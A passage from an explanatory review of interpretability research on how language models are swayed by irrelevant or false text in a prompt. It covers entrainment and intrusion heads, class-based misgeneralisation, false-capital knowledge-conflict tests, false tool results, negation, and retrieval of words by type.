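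In tests on 836 facts about which country a landmark is in, a sentence about another landmark raised the logit of the wrong country it named by 5.4 and that country's probability from about 0.1% to 4%. The right country's probability fell from 51% to 49%. For cities, where the right country started at 75%, the mentioned country reached only 3%. A country named in an unrelated sentence would probably gain a similar amount or somewhat less, because the sentence would not provide a parallel example. If so, a model that knows the city's country well should rarely switch to the mentioned one.

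The city questions also show that mentioning a word can make the right answer less likely even when the model doesn't copy the word. A random word cut the average probability of the right country from 75% to 63%, but the word's own probability was only about 0.2%, so nearly all the lost probability went to other tokens. Niu and colleagues' example has no punctuation between the random word and the question, so the odd prompt may account for some of the loss. With an irrelevant sentence instead, the right country's probability was 77%, slightly above the original 75%.

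### Why entrainment is not induction

Induction needs a repeated cue, such as the second "Kofi" in the earlier example. A single random word at the start of a prompt has no text before it for the end of the question to repeat, so induction can't explain why the word's score still rose. Induction can add to the effect when a related sentence and the question share wording, as in the Iraq example.

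Niu and colleagues also looked for the attention heads responsible. They used an automatic search over the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B that rewarded a wide gap between the right answer and the mentioned one, and penalised switching off many heads. Switching a head off here means setting its output to zero. For questions about capitals, the search chose 36 heads, which they call entrainment heads. These were the average logits on questions that the search had not used:

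| | Bare prompt | With a sentence about another capital |
|---|---|---|
| Right capital, all heads on | 19.51 | 20.68 |
| Mentioned capital, all heads on | 8.75 | 12.99 |
| Right capital, 36 heads off | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Mentioned capital, 36 heads off | 7.87 | 8.01 |

With the heads turned off, the mention raised the wrong capital's logit by only 0.14, compared with 4.24 when they were on. The extra sentence still helped the right capital. The heads therefore seem to cause much of the mention's boost to the wrong capital, but little of the help that a parallel example gives the right one.

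The search used related sentences, so some of the 36 heads may perform induction. The results with random words show that entrainment can occur without a repeated cue, but not that these heads produce it in that case.

The search also selects a different set of heads each time it is run. Five further runs for capitals selected between 60 and 96 heads each, and any two runs shared 32% to 55% of their combined heads, compared with at most about 5% for random choice. The same broad group evidently matters each time, but many of its heads are interchangeable.

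The other relations had their own sets of 30 to 110 heads. For landmarks, switching off the capital heads widened the gap between the right and wrong countries from 3.9 to 6.1, while switching off the landmark heads widened it to 9.7. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that entrainment heads are specific to a relation or task. Zheng and Shi call this view a mixed-circuit account and point out that, if it is right, an engineer might have to search for heads again for each new relation.

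Switching off the capital heads had little effect on general performance, with average accuracy on ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, falling from 56.3% to 55.5%. But on landmark questions with no distracting text, the right country was the top token in 54.5% of cases, down from 72%. Niu and colleagues set this measure aside as unstable because some questions have several acceptable answers, and they report that the right country was among the top three tokens about as often as before. Their explanation fits questions about the colour of an apple better than questions about the country of a landmark, although the top token can also be "the" at the start of a correct answer. The heads may help the model recall countries as well as copy them.

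### Irrelevant text that weakens the right answer

A right answer can lose ground because a competitor gains or because its own score falls. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measure these separately. They use the same change in log-probability, Δ, that Liu and Chu use for entrainment, and for the right answer g they also take the change in its logit,

gold-logit shift = ℓ(g | context, question) − ℓ(g | question)

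Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the right one has a logit of 9 and the wrong one a logit of 5. The right answer then has a probability of 98%. If a mention raises the wrong answer's logit to 8, the right answer's probability drops to 73%, even though its own logit hasn't changed and the gold-logit shift is therefore zero. A negative shift would mean that the text had also lowered the right answer's logit.

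Kukreja and colleagues sort context into five classes. Their running example asks for the capital of Germany:

| Class | What the added text contains | Shift in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | a statement that Berlin is the German capital | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual | a false statement that Munich is the German capital | −2.6 |
| Related | a true statement about the French capital | +1.8 |
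| Irrelevant | a remark that computers are useful | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | a remark about computers and mathematical simulations | −2.3 |
| Random | the single word "Calculator" | −0.2 |

"Counterfactual" has a different meaning here from the one in the work on entrainment, because the false sentence concerns Germany itself.

The experiments covered five models with public weights, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 XL. A short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by an average of 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the models and raised it by 0.5 in Qwen. A paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered it in all five, by 0.5 to 1.9. The short sentence lowered it by 1.45 in Llama-3.1-8B, close to the 1.23 that Niu and colleagues found with irrelevant sentences. Some of the experiments used the most damaging sentence for each question, and randomly chosen sentences did less harm,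 so these figures do not predict the effect in an average prompt.

The early lookup of facts about Germany remained effectively unchanged when an irrelevant sentence came first, so the loss did not begin at the subject. The MLP layers also looked up associations for the irrelevant words, adding related information to the vector at "Computers" as they did at "Germany".

Kukreja and colleagues then tested whether heads copy such words without a repeated cue. They took a text of the form A B … A and replaced only the first A with a different token. The copying heads still copied B, but their direct contribution to it fell to between 7% and 26% of its original size, depending on the model. Heads chosen for induction kept at most 4% of theirs.

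A head may also copy several words at once. In "Springs compress under load", it can spread its attention over "springs", "compress" and "load" and write a blend of all three. Kukreja and colleagues call this diffuse parroting. They predicted a head's output by weighting each word's direction by the head's attention to that word, then checked whether shuffling the weights made the prediction worse. Shuffling made it worse for two to seven of the ten copying heads in each model, but for at most one of the ten comparison heads. The blend matched only a small part of the heads' full output.

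Copying accounted for little of the harm. When the researchers stopped eight copying heads from attending to irrelevant text, the right answer's logit changed by about 0.01 or less in four models and rose by 0.1 in Pythia-6.9B.

### Intrusion heads

Kukreja and colleagues scored each head to find those more closely tied to the loss. For each prompt, let a be the head's total attention from the last position to the irrelevant text, and D the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit.

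score = average of a × max(0, D on the bare prompt − D with the irrelevant text)

If a head gives 30% of its attention to the irrelevant text and its support for the right answer drops from 0.5 to 0.2, it scores 0.09 on that prompt. A head scores zero if it gives the text no attention or if its support doesn't drop. Kukreja and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

The heads also promote words from the irrelevant text, although the score takes no account of copying. The researchers separated the part of each head's output that came from the added text from the rest. In GPT-2 XL, the selected heads' combined contribution to the irrelevant words rose by 7.08, of which 5.22 came directly from the added text. Their support for the right answer fell by 2.95, but only 0.04 of that fall came from the added text. The rest came from a weaker contribution from the question. When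 the added word is "Computers" and the answer is "Berlin", the heads add material about computers and separately pass on less of what favours "Berlin", rather than using "Computers" to oppose "Berlin".

Attention weights explain part of this. A head's weights add up to 1, so any attention it gives to new text must come from elsewhere. In GPT-2 XL, the heads moved about a quarter of their attention to the added sentence, partly from the words that state the relation. In Llama-3.1-8B, they moved only 9%, nearly all of it from the marker that opens the text, and their combined support for the right answer fell by just 0.06. Adding any text also causes some of the drop in support for the right answer. When Kukreja and colleagues compared irrelevant sentences with neutral filler of the same length, that drop shrank considerably, but the rise in support for the irrelevant words remained.

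A model may answer wrongly after an irrelevant sentence because it has copied a word from that sentence, because its support for the right answer has weakened, or both. *The Intrusion Pathway* therefore does not treat copying alone as the cause of wrong answers. A test for this kind of copying has to check that the wrong answer is the mentioned word and that the word's score has risen.

Intrusion heads and entrainment heads also look like different groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads was among the 36 entrainment heads for capitals. That alone is weak evidence, because two random sets of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average. Their positions are stronger evidence, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

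### Whether a country stands out in an unrelated sentence

A mentioned word can be the right kind of answer, as "Peru" is for a question about Lyon's country, or the wrong kind, as "Computers" is for a question about Germany's capital. Kukreja and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this difference. In each model, they picked ten heads in the middle layers that attend strongly to an answer when the prompt states it. They then independently varied whether the mentioned word was of the type the question asks for and whether it appeared in a matching sentence. For the question about Germany, a wrong city such as "Madrid" could appear inside or outside a statement about a capital, and a word that is not a city could appear inside one.

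These heads gave 19% to 27% of their attention to the right answer when a matching sentence stated it, and about 1% to unrelated filler. They also attended strongly to a candidate of the expected type, even when it was outside a matching sentence.

This supports part of the case for dummy copying of an unrelated country. The behaviour of these ten heads suggests that a question about countries can make heads attend more to country names, which the previous section's additive account did not settle. "Peru" would then get a larger boost from being mentioned than "films" does. "Peru" also comes at the end of its sentence, where the experiment put its candidates.

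The researchers chose the heads for attending to correct answers, so other heads may be less sensitive to type. Attention determines only where a head reads, so the experiment does not show that the heads raised the logit of "Madrid" or that any model answered with it.

Kukreja and colleagues also tried adding sentences about another country's geography. The intrusion heads still attended to the added text, and the right answer's logit still fell. The researchers give no figures for this result and do not say how the other country's score changed. Neither study therefore measures a country's probability after an unrelated sentence names it, which is the test that matters most here.

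### Masking about ten heads

If intrusion heads lose support for the right answer partly by attending to irrelevant text, blocking that attention should help. Kukreja and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the added text in about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, after excluding heads that retrieve useful information from the prompt.

Blocking, or masking, a head's attention to the added text removes what the head would have copied from it. It also scales up the head's other attention weights, because they must again add up to 1. If a quarter of the head's attention was on the added text, the other weights grow by a third.

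They chose the heads on simple factual questions and then used the same heads on four harder tasks. With C for accuracy without the distracting text, D for accuracy with it and E for accuracy after the intervention, recovery is

R = 100 × (E − D) / (C − D)

For example, Llama-3.1-8B solved 64% of one set of maths problems, 47% after the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence, and 59% with the mask. The mask recovered 12 of the 17 lost points, or 71%. These are the averages across models:

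| Task | Ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Clean activation restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with extra quantities (GSM-DC) | 57% | 29% | 97% |
| Maths problems with one extra sentence (GSM-IC) | 59% | 28% | 109% |
| Questions that need two passages (HotpotQA) | 49% | 30% | 86% |
| Biomedical questions (PubMedQA) | 63% | 36% | 99% |
| Average | 57% | 31% | 98% |

The last column comes from activation patching. At each step, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position of one late layer with its value from a run without the distracting text. In practice, an operator could do this only with a clean version of the prompt. The mask doesn't require a clean run, but someone must still identify the irrelevant part of the prompt. Masking twenty heads helped less, probably because some of them also read useful text.

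The 57% average is somewhat uncertain. An appendix to the same paper gives 45% for the biomedical questions, which would lower the average to 52%. Results also varied by condition. With eight extra passages in HotpotQA, the mask raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 18% to 47%, compared with 68% without the extra passages. On PubMedQA, one extra abstract happened to improve Pythia-6.9B's answers, and the mask lowered its score by nine points.

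None of these tasks resembles a question about a city's country. On short factual questions, a similar mask on twenty heads in Llama-3.1-8B raised the log-probability of the right answer by only 0.006 after a short irrelevant sentence, which could be chance. After a long paragraph, it lowered the log-probability slightly. In GPT-2 XL, the mask raised it by 0.08 after the short sentence and 0.28 after the long paragraph. The 57% is a share of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text, and much of that loss may have nothing to do with copying a word.

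### From "Honda" to "Japanese"

An irrelevant sentence can also lead the model to an answer that the sentence does not contain. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3 8B the prompt "Honda Civic, produced by Honda. The original language of A Secret was". The model answered "Japanese", although it had answered "French" without the sentence about Honda.

Plain copying can't explain the answer "Japanese", because that word is not in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues propose that the model combines the class of answer the question asks for, here a language, with a feature of the irrelevant entity, here Honda's country. They call this class-based misgeneralisation. Similarly, a sentence about the Council of States of Switzerland led a model to place Alpha Island in Europe.

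The test covered 39 kinds of factual question and paired about 27,600 questions with 3,900 unrelated statements each, for a total of 106 million prompts. In Llama-3 8B, adding an unrelated statement changed the answer in 38.3% of cases, but accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%. Many changes replaced one wrong answer with another, and others partly offset each other. Of all cases, 11.5% went from right to wrong, which is about a quarter of the answers that had been right, while 7.4% went from wrong to right.

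To isolate the influence of the irrelevant sentence, Cheng and colleagues looked for answers that were among the model's top three with the sentence but outside its top ten without it. Such an answer came first in about a quarter of cases. They then examined 500 of these answers by hand, including some that had not come first. Of these, 81.6% used an identifiable feature of the irrelevant sentence, 84.4% were the kind of thing the question asked for, and 71% did both.

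The 71% includes copied answers. Cheng and colleagues treat copying as a special case, in which the prompt already contains a word of the right class. For example, when the prompt stated that Dominique Sanda's mother tongue is French, the model gave French as the original language of *Puss in Boots*. They report a high rate of copying in such cases but give no figure. That figure would have been one of the most direct measurements of how often a model repeats a candidate answer that the prompt doesn't link to the question.

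Class-based misgeneralisation makes an answer of "Peru" harder to interpret. After the sentence about Peruvian films, a head may have copied the word, or the model may have combined the class "country" with the general topic of the sentence, as it did with Honda. A second sentence that evokes Peru without naming it, such as one about a hike to Machu Picchu, would help distinguish these explanations. If the hike sentence raised the likelihood of "Peru" as much as the film sentence did, the mention of the word itself would have contributed little. A count of copied words would also miss the possible error described in the previous section, in which a mention of Peru leads a model to give "Lima" as the capital of France.

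The model's internal activity fits the two-step account fairly well. Cheng and colleagues used the logit lens to read the model's provisional answers after each layer. On average, words for the class, such as "languages", ranked highest in the early layers, and specific answers began to rise around the middle layers. In one example, "English" overtook "languages" at about layer 20, and "Japanese" overtook "English" only in the last layer.

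They also used causal tracing to follow information from the irrelevant statement and from the question to the last position. Information from the question's subject began to arrive at about layer 8, and information from the statement at about layer 17. Both routes were active whichever answer scored higher, but the statement's route was stronger when its answer did.

Blocking the flow of information from the irrelevant statement at layers 17 and 24 changed many answers. In 1,000 cases where the model had given the statement's answer, the average probability of that answer fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, while that of the question's own answer rose from 8.6% to 14.8%. The model switched to the question's answer in 465 cases; in the rest, it kept the statement's answer or gave a different one. Blocking two randomly chosen layers lowered the probability of the statement's answer only to 21%.

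Larger models from the same families were about as susceptible. The top answer was due to the irrelevant statement in about 24% of cases for Llama-3 70B, compared with about 25% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The rates for the two sizes of Pythia were also close, at 32% and 34%. These were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and all the models in the work on entrainment, intrusion and misgeneralisation date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different in current assistants.

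## What happens when the prompt states a false fact

A prompt can contradict a fact that a model has stored. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and a widely reused test of it comes from Yu and colleagues. A typical prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:".

Unlike the sentence about Peruvian films, this one makes the mentioned word relevant to the answer, so "London" might come from relational reading or dummy copying.

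### Which answer wins in Pythia and GPT-2

Yu and colleagues paired 248 countries with one another's capitals and tested GPT-2 models and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia-1.4b gave the right capital 43% of the time and the false one 26%. In the remaining 31% it named neither and usually just repeated the country, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda".

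The researchers also counted how often each name occurs in the Pile, the 210 million documents on which Pythia trained. The more often a country was mentioned, the more often the models gave its real capital. Larger models answered correctly more often overall, improving first on frequently mentioned countries and then on rarer ones. Both results fit recall, since more training text about a country should strengthen the model's association between that country and its capital.

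Models also repeated a common false capital such as Beijing less often than a rare one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. If a mention added the same amount to any word's score, we would expect the opposite, because common words tend to start with higher scores. Perhaps the model's learned association between Beijing and China counteracts the false claim, which would mean that the model uses more than the word's presence in the prompt. But copy suppression could have the same effect, because suppression heads act most on words that the model already predicts. Yu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

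### Reversing one attention head

Yu and colleagues then looked for heads that favour one answer over the other. They took 100 prompts that Pythia-1.4b had answered with the right capital and 100 with the false one, and measured how much each of its 384 heads added directly to the logits of the two capitals. Head 15.7 consistently favoured the right capital, so they called it a memory head. They also picked an in-context head in layer 19 that favoured the false capital (the paper gives its number as 19.14, 19.12 and 19.4 in different places).

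Multiplying a head's output by a factor α adjusts its effect on the answer. Setting α to 1 leaves the effect unchanged, 0 switches the head off, and a negative value reverses the effect. With α = −0.7 for the memory head, Pythia-1.4b gave the false capital 86.2% of the time (the abstract says 88%) and the right one 4% of the time. The country's frequency no longer made a difference. Strengthening a head had less effect. Strengthening the memory head raised right answers from 43% to 50%, and strengthening the in-context head raised false answers by 12 percentage points.

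Head 15.7 seems to promote words related to places rather than true answers in particular. One direction in its OV matrix promotes "Italian", "Naples" and "pasta", and many others promote place names. When Yu and colleagues applied the same settings to other kinds of facts, such as which company developed a computer chip, both correct and false answers became less common. Later researchers have disputed how neatly heads divide into those that use memory and those that use context.

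The rise to 86% may come from the model repeating the prompt's wording, so it also doesn't show that the model treated the false sentence as true more often. Before the change, 7,961 of the 62,992 answers began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is". Afterwards 57,440 did, and 92% of those went on to give the false capital. These opening words repeat the start of the false sentence, which is enough for an induction head to supply "London". Yu and colleagues suggest that turning the memory head down makes the model copy from the prompt, which could explain much of the increase, though they say this idea needs more testing.

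### The same test on 31 models

A 2026 replication tested 31 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 47,299 of these prompts about capitals. It also covered five other relations: athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters, companies' founders, and official languages. The table shows the share of prompts about capitals that some of these models answered correctly despite the false sentence. The replication team sorted countries into ten equal groups by how common their names are in general text, and the last column averages all ten groups.

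| Model | Rarest countries | Most common countries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6% | 55% | 31% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 11% | 67% | 39% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 18% | 80% | 64% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10% | 65% | 34% |
| Pythia-12B | 11% | 75% | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 9% | 12% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 63% | 93% | 89% |

Larger models did tend to give more right answers within each family, but the trend is uneven. Pythia-2.8B, the largest Pythia model that Yu and colleagues tested, turns out to be the high point of its family. In the post-trained Qwen3 models, size and right answers on capitals were almost unrelated. (Post-training is the further training that turns a model that continues text into an assistant.)

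The frequency effect is clear in most of the models but disappears in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-14B almost always gave the false capital, so there were hardly any right answers in which a difference between rare and common countries could show. The lack of an effect need not mean that the two models know rare and common countries equally well.

How often a model prefers the right capital depends heavily on how the question is worded. The replication team asked for the capital in five different ways while leaving the false sentence unchanged. Qwen3-14B never preferred the right capital with the standard question-and-answer wording, but preferred it 95% of the time with a version labelled "of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2% to 95%. The paper reports the largest effect of wording as 80 percentage points in its abstract and 95 in its conclusion. The lower figure appears to come from a comparison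 of Pythia models alone, and the higher one is the result for Qwen3-14B when all 31 models are included.

Because this effect is so large, a figure such as Qwen3-14B's 1% measures one model's response to one prompt format and is only weak evidence of how firmly the model stores facts.

Post-training had no consistent effect. On capitals, the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3 were right 22 to 57 percentage points more often than the base versions, while the versions trained for reasoning were right 7 to 22 points less often. Post-training lowered the share of right answers in four sizes of Qwen3 and raised it in one. These tests used plain text without a chat format and allowed ten tokens for the answer, so the reasoning models had no room to reason. The results are a poor guide to how the same models behave as assistants.

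### Text between the false sentence and the question

When the replication team inserted 128 tokens of prose about biology between the false sentence and the question, the share of prompts on which Pythia-2.8B preferred the false capital rose from 29% to 93%. When the team moved the prose in front of the false sentence, so that the false sentence came right before the question, the share was only 41%. If copying simply favoured recent words, the share would have been higher with the prose in front.

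The effect is inconsistent across other model families. The same prose raised the share by 18 points in Qwen3-1.7B but lowered it by 28 in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. In the Pythia models, encyclopaedia text about the false capital's own country raised the share no more than text about an unrelated country did.

A fluent passage supporting the false claim misled models much more reliably than a bare sentence did. Across all six relations, it raised the rate of false answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. In Qwen3-Base-8B, the rate rose from 39% to 97%. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise found that models keep to their stored knowledge more often when the false text is less plausible. Models available only through a company's service are vulnerable too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on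 tasks that call for stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained highly plausible false text.

### When the model never knew the answer

A model may give the false answer because it never learned the true one. Suppose a model has learned 60% of the capitals in a test. It repeats the false capital half the time when it has learned the true one, and always when it hasn't. It will give the false capital in 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 70% of cases, but the false sentence overrides something the model has learned in only 30% of cases.

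The replication team used bare prompts, which contained no false answer, to check whether the models knew the facts. Some small models rarely or never named the right author of a book or founder of a company. Their false answers to those questions therefore show a lack of knowledge and should not be counted as a preference for the prompt.

The team also tried an easier measure, which compares the probabilities of the right answer and the false one on the bare prompt. Every model gave the right answer the higher probability at least half the time in every category. The team takes this as a sign that the models store something about the correct answers, but the figures nearest 50% don't support that, because picking between the two answers at random would also be right about half the time.

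Missing facts also complicate the frequency effect, since a model is least likely to know the capitals of rarely mentioned countries. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes a test that excludes missing facts by keeping only questions a model can answer correctly without help, then adding the false statement. The remaining facts can still differ in strength. For example, a model may assign the correct capital a probability of 99% for one country and 40% for another.

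### False results from a tool

*MemToC*, a benchmark by Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), applies the same precaution to tools, the programs that a model can call to look something up. It uses 542 factual questions with short answers, such as names and dates. Each model first had to give its best guess without a tool. It then got the same question with a tool result, which the researchers had made either correct or false. The false results were plausible answers of the right type.

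| Model | Kept its right answer against a false result | Followed a correct result after a wrong guess | Repeated a false result after a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% |

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did only a little better, keeping its right answer in 21% of cases. Two people read 120 of the models' responses to false results, and none of the responses acknowledged that the result disagreed with what the model had said before.

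The model had just given the right answer, so ignorance can't explain most of these errors, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. In two of the four model families, a probe of the internal activations still ranked the right answer near the top while the model was repeating the false one. In those families, recall seems to have worked, but the model repeated the tool result instead.

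The models deferred to the tool nearly as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Deferring to a tool is often sensible, and the models had no means of checking this one. Prompting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge which source was more likely to be correct raised the share of its own right answers that it kept by 32 points, but lowered the share of correct tool results that it followed by 9 points. With this prompt, the model also declined to answer much less often when the tool failed.

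MemToC separates the two routes from the prompt no better than the test with capitals does. A tool result answers a particular question, so a model that repeats the value may have linked it to that question or simply copied it. When the same false value appeared in a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen2.5-7B repeated it 35 points less often in cases where its own guess had also been wrong. This is a small clue about the route, because copying that depended only on the word's presence would not produce such a drop. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the drop was 11 points, and the other three models tested showed no clear change.

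### What the answer "London" can show

Adding one term to the additive account from the earlier section on attention heads makes the problem precise. As before, r is the gain from being the right type of answer, s is the gain from recall, and c is the gain from appearing in the prompt. The new term, b, is whatever the model adds because the false sentence links London to Poland.

ℓ(Warsaw) = r + s

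ℓ(London) = r + c + b

"London" wins if c + b is greater than s. With s = 6, a model with c = 7 and b = 0 answers "London" by pure dummy copying. A model with c = 2 and b = 5 gives the same answer by the same margin, mostly through relational reading. Counting answers to more prompts of this kind would not distinguish the two models, because only the sum of c and b affects the result. If the model gives the right capital on the bare prompt, we can conclude that the false prompt overrode the weights, but we can't tell whether the model used what the sentence says about Poland.

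A version that runs from city to country is even harder to interpret. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The second sentence repeats the first word for word up to the missing country, so induction alone can produce "Italy". They chose this design to study what restrains induction. When they disabled 12 neurons in the last layer of the model Phi-1.5, it switched to the prompt's answer in 2.5% of the cases where it had previously given neither that answer nor the one from memory, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Where it had previously answered from memory, it switched in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random sets. The 12 neurons seem to reduce copying, but only very slightly.

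To estimate b, an experimenter could compare "The capital of Poland is London" with "The capital of Kenya is London" before the same question about Poland. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports a broad comparison along these lines, covering 122 relations and six Pythia models. It measures the effect of a context c on a question q with a persuasion score,

ψ = Σ P(a | c, q) log [P(a | c, q) / P(a | q)]

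where the sum runs over the possible answers a. A score of zero means that the context changed nothing. For at least 95% of the open questions (those that do not ask for yes or no), contexts that named the queried entity scored significantly higher than contexts that did not.

This suggests that b is greater than zero, but the evidence is indirect. The score rises with any change in the probabilities, including one that makes the mentioned answer less likely. Naming Poland in both the sentence and the question also gives the model more repeated words, which could strengthen copying even if the model doesn't use the stated relation.

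The effect of repeating the false sentence, however, suggests copying. In the 2026 replication, Pythia models of every size favoured the false capital in 85% to 97% of cases when the sentence appeared twice. With one copy, Pythia-2.8B did so in 29% of cases. The second copy adds no information about Poland, but it gives copying heads another place to read "London" from and sets a pattern of repeating the sentence. A model that treated repetition as a sign of truth would also change its answer, but it is hard to see why one extra copy would have such a large effect on so small a model.

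### Stating that London is not the capital

Changing "is" to "is not" keeps London and Poland in the same sentence but removes any reason to answer "London". A model that understands the sentence should have b at or below zero, while c should stay about the same. The replication team tested this on the Pythia models, with and without the biology prose, and recorded how often each model gave the false capital a higher probability than the correct one.

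| Pythia model | "is London" | "is not London" | "is London", then prose | "is not London", then prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96% | 97% | 93% | 94% |
| 410M | 89% | 81% | 90% | 84% |
| 1B | 84% | 68% | 70% | 51% |
| 1.4B | 47% | 27% | 95% | 83% |
| 2.8B | 29% | 9% | 93% | 64% |
| 6.9B | 54% | 23% | 81% | 52% |
| 12B | 51% | 9% | 62% | 26% |

The smallest model responded the same way to the claim and its denial, so it almost certainly wasn't using what the sentence asserts. The largest model preferred "London" in 51% of cases after the claim and 9% after the denial. Its answers depended heavily on the meaning of the sentence, which the standard version of the test can't show.

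We still can't count the 9% as dummy copying and the other 42 points as relational reading, because a model may link London to Poland but miss the word "not". Its answer then looks like dummy copying but isn't. Even recent models often make such mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that models repeat their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases when the question is negated, for instance by answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. That question doesn't contain "Madrid", so the model can't have copied it from the prompt.

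Negated prompts could also lead to an undercount of dummy copying. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Language Models Process Negation* that Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B handle negation partly by suppressing concepts related to the negated phrase. If Pythia does something similar, "is not London" would lower the score for "London" regardless of what had raised it, and dummy copying in the original prompt would go uncounted. The direction of the effect also varies with the subject. *Context versus Prior Knowledge* reports that in Pythia-6.9b, negated contexts changed the answers significantly more than plain ones for some questions and significantly less for others.

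The columns with prose are more informative about copying. In Pythia-2.8B, the prose raised the preference for "London" by 64 points when the sentence stated that London was the capital, and by 55 points when it stated that London was not. In Pythia-6.9B, the increases were 27 and 29 points. At every model size, the effects of the prose with the claim and with the denial differed by at most 9 points, so the effect hardly depended on what the sentence stated about London. We would expect this if the prose mainly changed the balance between copying and recall.

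Another possibility is that "not" has less effect on the models as the text gets longer. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that telling a model not to mention something can make that thing more accessible to the model, and that longer intervening text strengthens the effect. But this can't explain why the prose also raised "London" after the plain claim, which contained no "not". Repeating the test with a sentence that makes London the capital of some other country would show how much of the increase depends on a link to Poland.

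## Whether the model uses the stated link between two entities

The false sentence about Poland mixes the gain that "London" gets from appearing in the prompt, c, with the gain it gets from its stated link to Poland, b. Two pairs in one prompt make it possible to separate them. Suppose a model reads

> Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.

and has to say which country Bob lives in. The experimenter then swaps the countries:

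> Alice lives in Thailand. Bob lives in France.

The prompt still contains every word, so a model that names a country just because it appears there should keep its answer. A model that uses the stated link should switch from "Thailand" to "France". The table shows the answers some simple rules would produce.

| Rule | Original, about Alice | Original, about Bob | Swapped, about Alice | Swapped, about Bob |
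|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the stated link | France | Thailand | Thailand | France |
| Always prefer "France" | France | France | France | France |
| Name the last country | Thailand | Thailand | France | France |
| Name the next country after the person's name | France | Thailand | Thailand | France |

A model that always names the last country in the prompt answers correctly both before and after the swap when the question is about Bob, but gets both questions about Alice wrong. The test therefore has to include questions about each person.

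The additive account from earlier sections shows how to estimate b. Let D be ℓ(Thailand) − ℓ(France), and let a be the amount by which the weights associate Bob's name with Thailand more than they do Alice's. Changing the question from Alice to Bob changes D by

2b + a before the swap

−2b + a after the swap

Any general preference for one country, or for the last country, is the same for both questions, so it cancels. Subtracting the second line from the first also cancels the stored association, leaving 4b.

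However, a model that names the first country after the person's name also gives the right answer in all four cases. Induction can produce much the same answers if the question repeats "Bob lives in". Ruling out these shortcuts requires further controls.

### Fetching a word by its type

The test needs two countries because if the prompt names only one, the model can find it by its type, without using what the prompt says about it. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) studied how models retrieve words from a text. In one task, the model is given a short story, for instance about a vet called Christopher in Valencia, and then a question such as "What is the city of the story?"

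They found that the model first compiles the request, building up a representation of what the question asks for at the last position. Later layers use this representation to fetch a word from the story. To test this, the researchers took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and patched it into the same position of another. Say the source prompt asks for the city of its story, while the target prompt tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name. In Pythia-2.8b, the result depended on the layer:

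| Layer of the patch | Answer |
|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | Bob, the target prompt's own answer |
| Layers 15 and 16 | Paris, the city in the target prompt's story |
| After layer 27 | The city in the source prompt's story |

In the middle layers, the patch carried the request for a city, which the later layers applied to the new story. It cannot have carried the answer, because "Paris" does not appear in the source prompt. Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models with up to 70 billion parameters on 15 tasks. In 98 of the 106 model-task combinations they analysed, the patch gave the expected word at least 70% of its normal probability. It also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the representation does not depend on the question's position.

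These results don't show whether the request is for the place where the story happens or simply for a city, because the researchers designed the stories so that each question has exactly one valid answer, and both requests lead to it. Some attention heads in Pythia-2.8b are even narrower, fetching the city only if it has one particular name, such as "Cusco".

In a separate test, Variengien and Winsor added a second city to the prompt. After the story, they put an instruction to answer the question for this story and a remark that "the next story is located in a city named", followed by the second city's name. Pythia-410m then named the second city, although the remark explicitly linked it to a different story. The much larger Pythia-12b usually still answered correctly.

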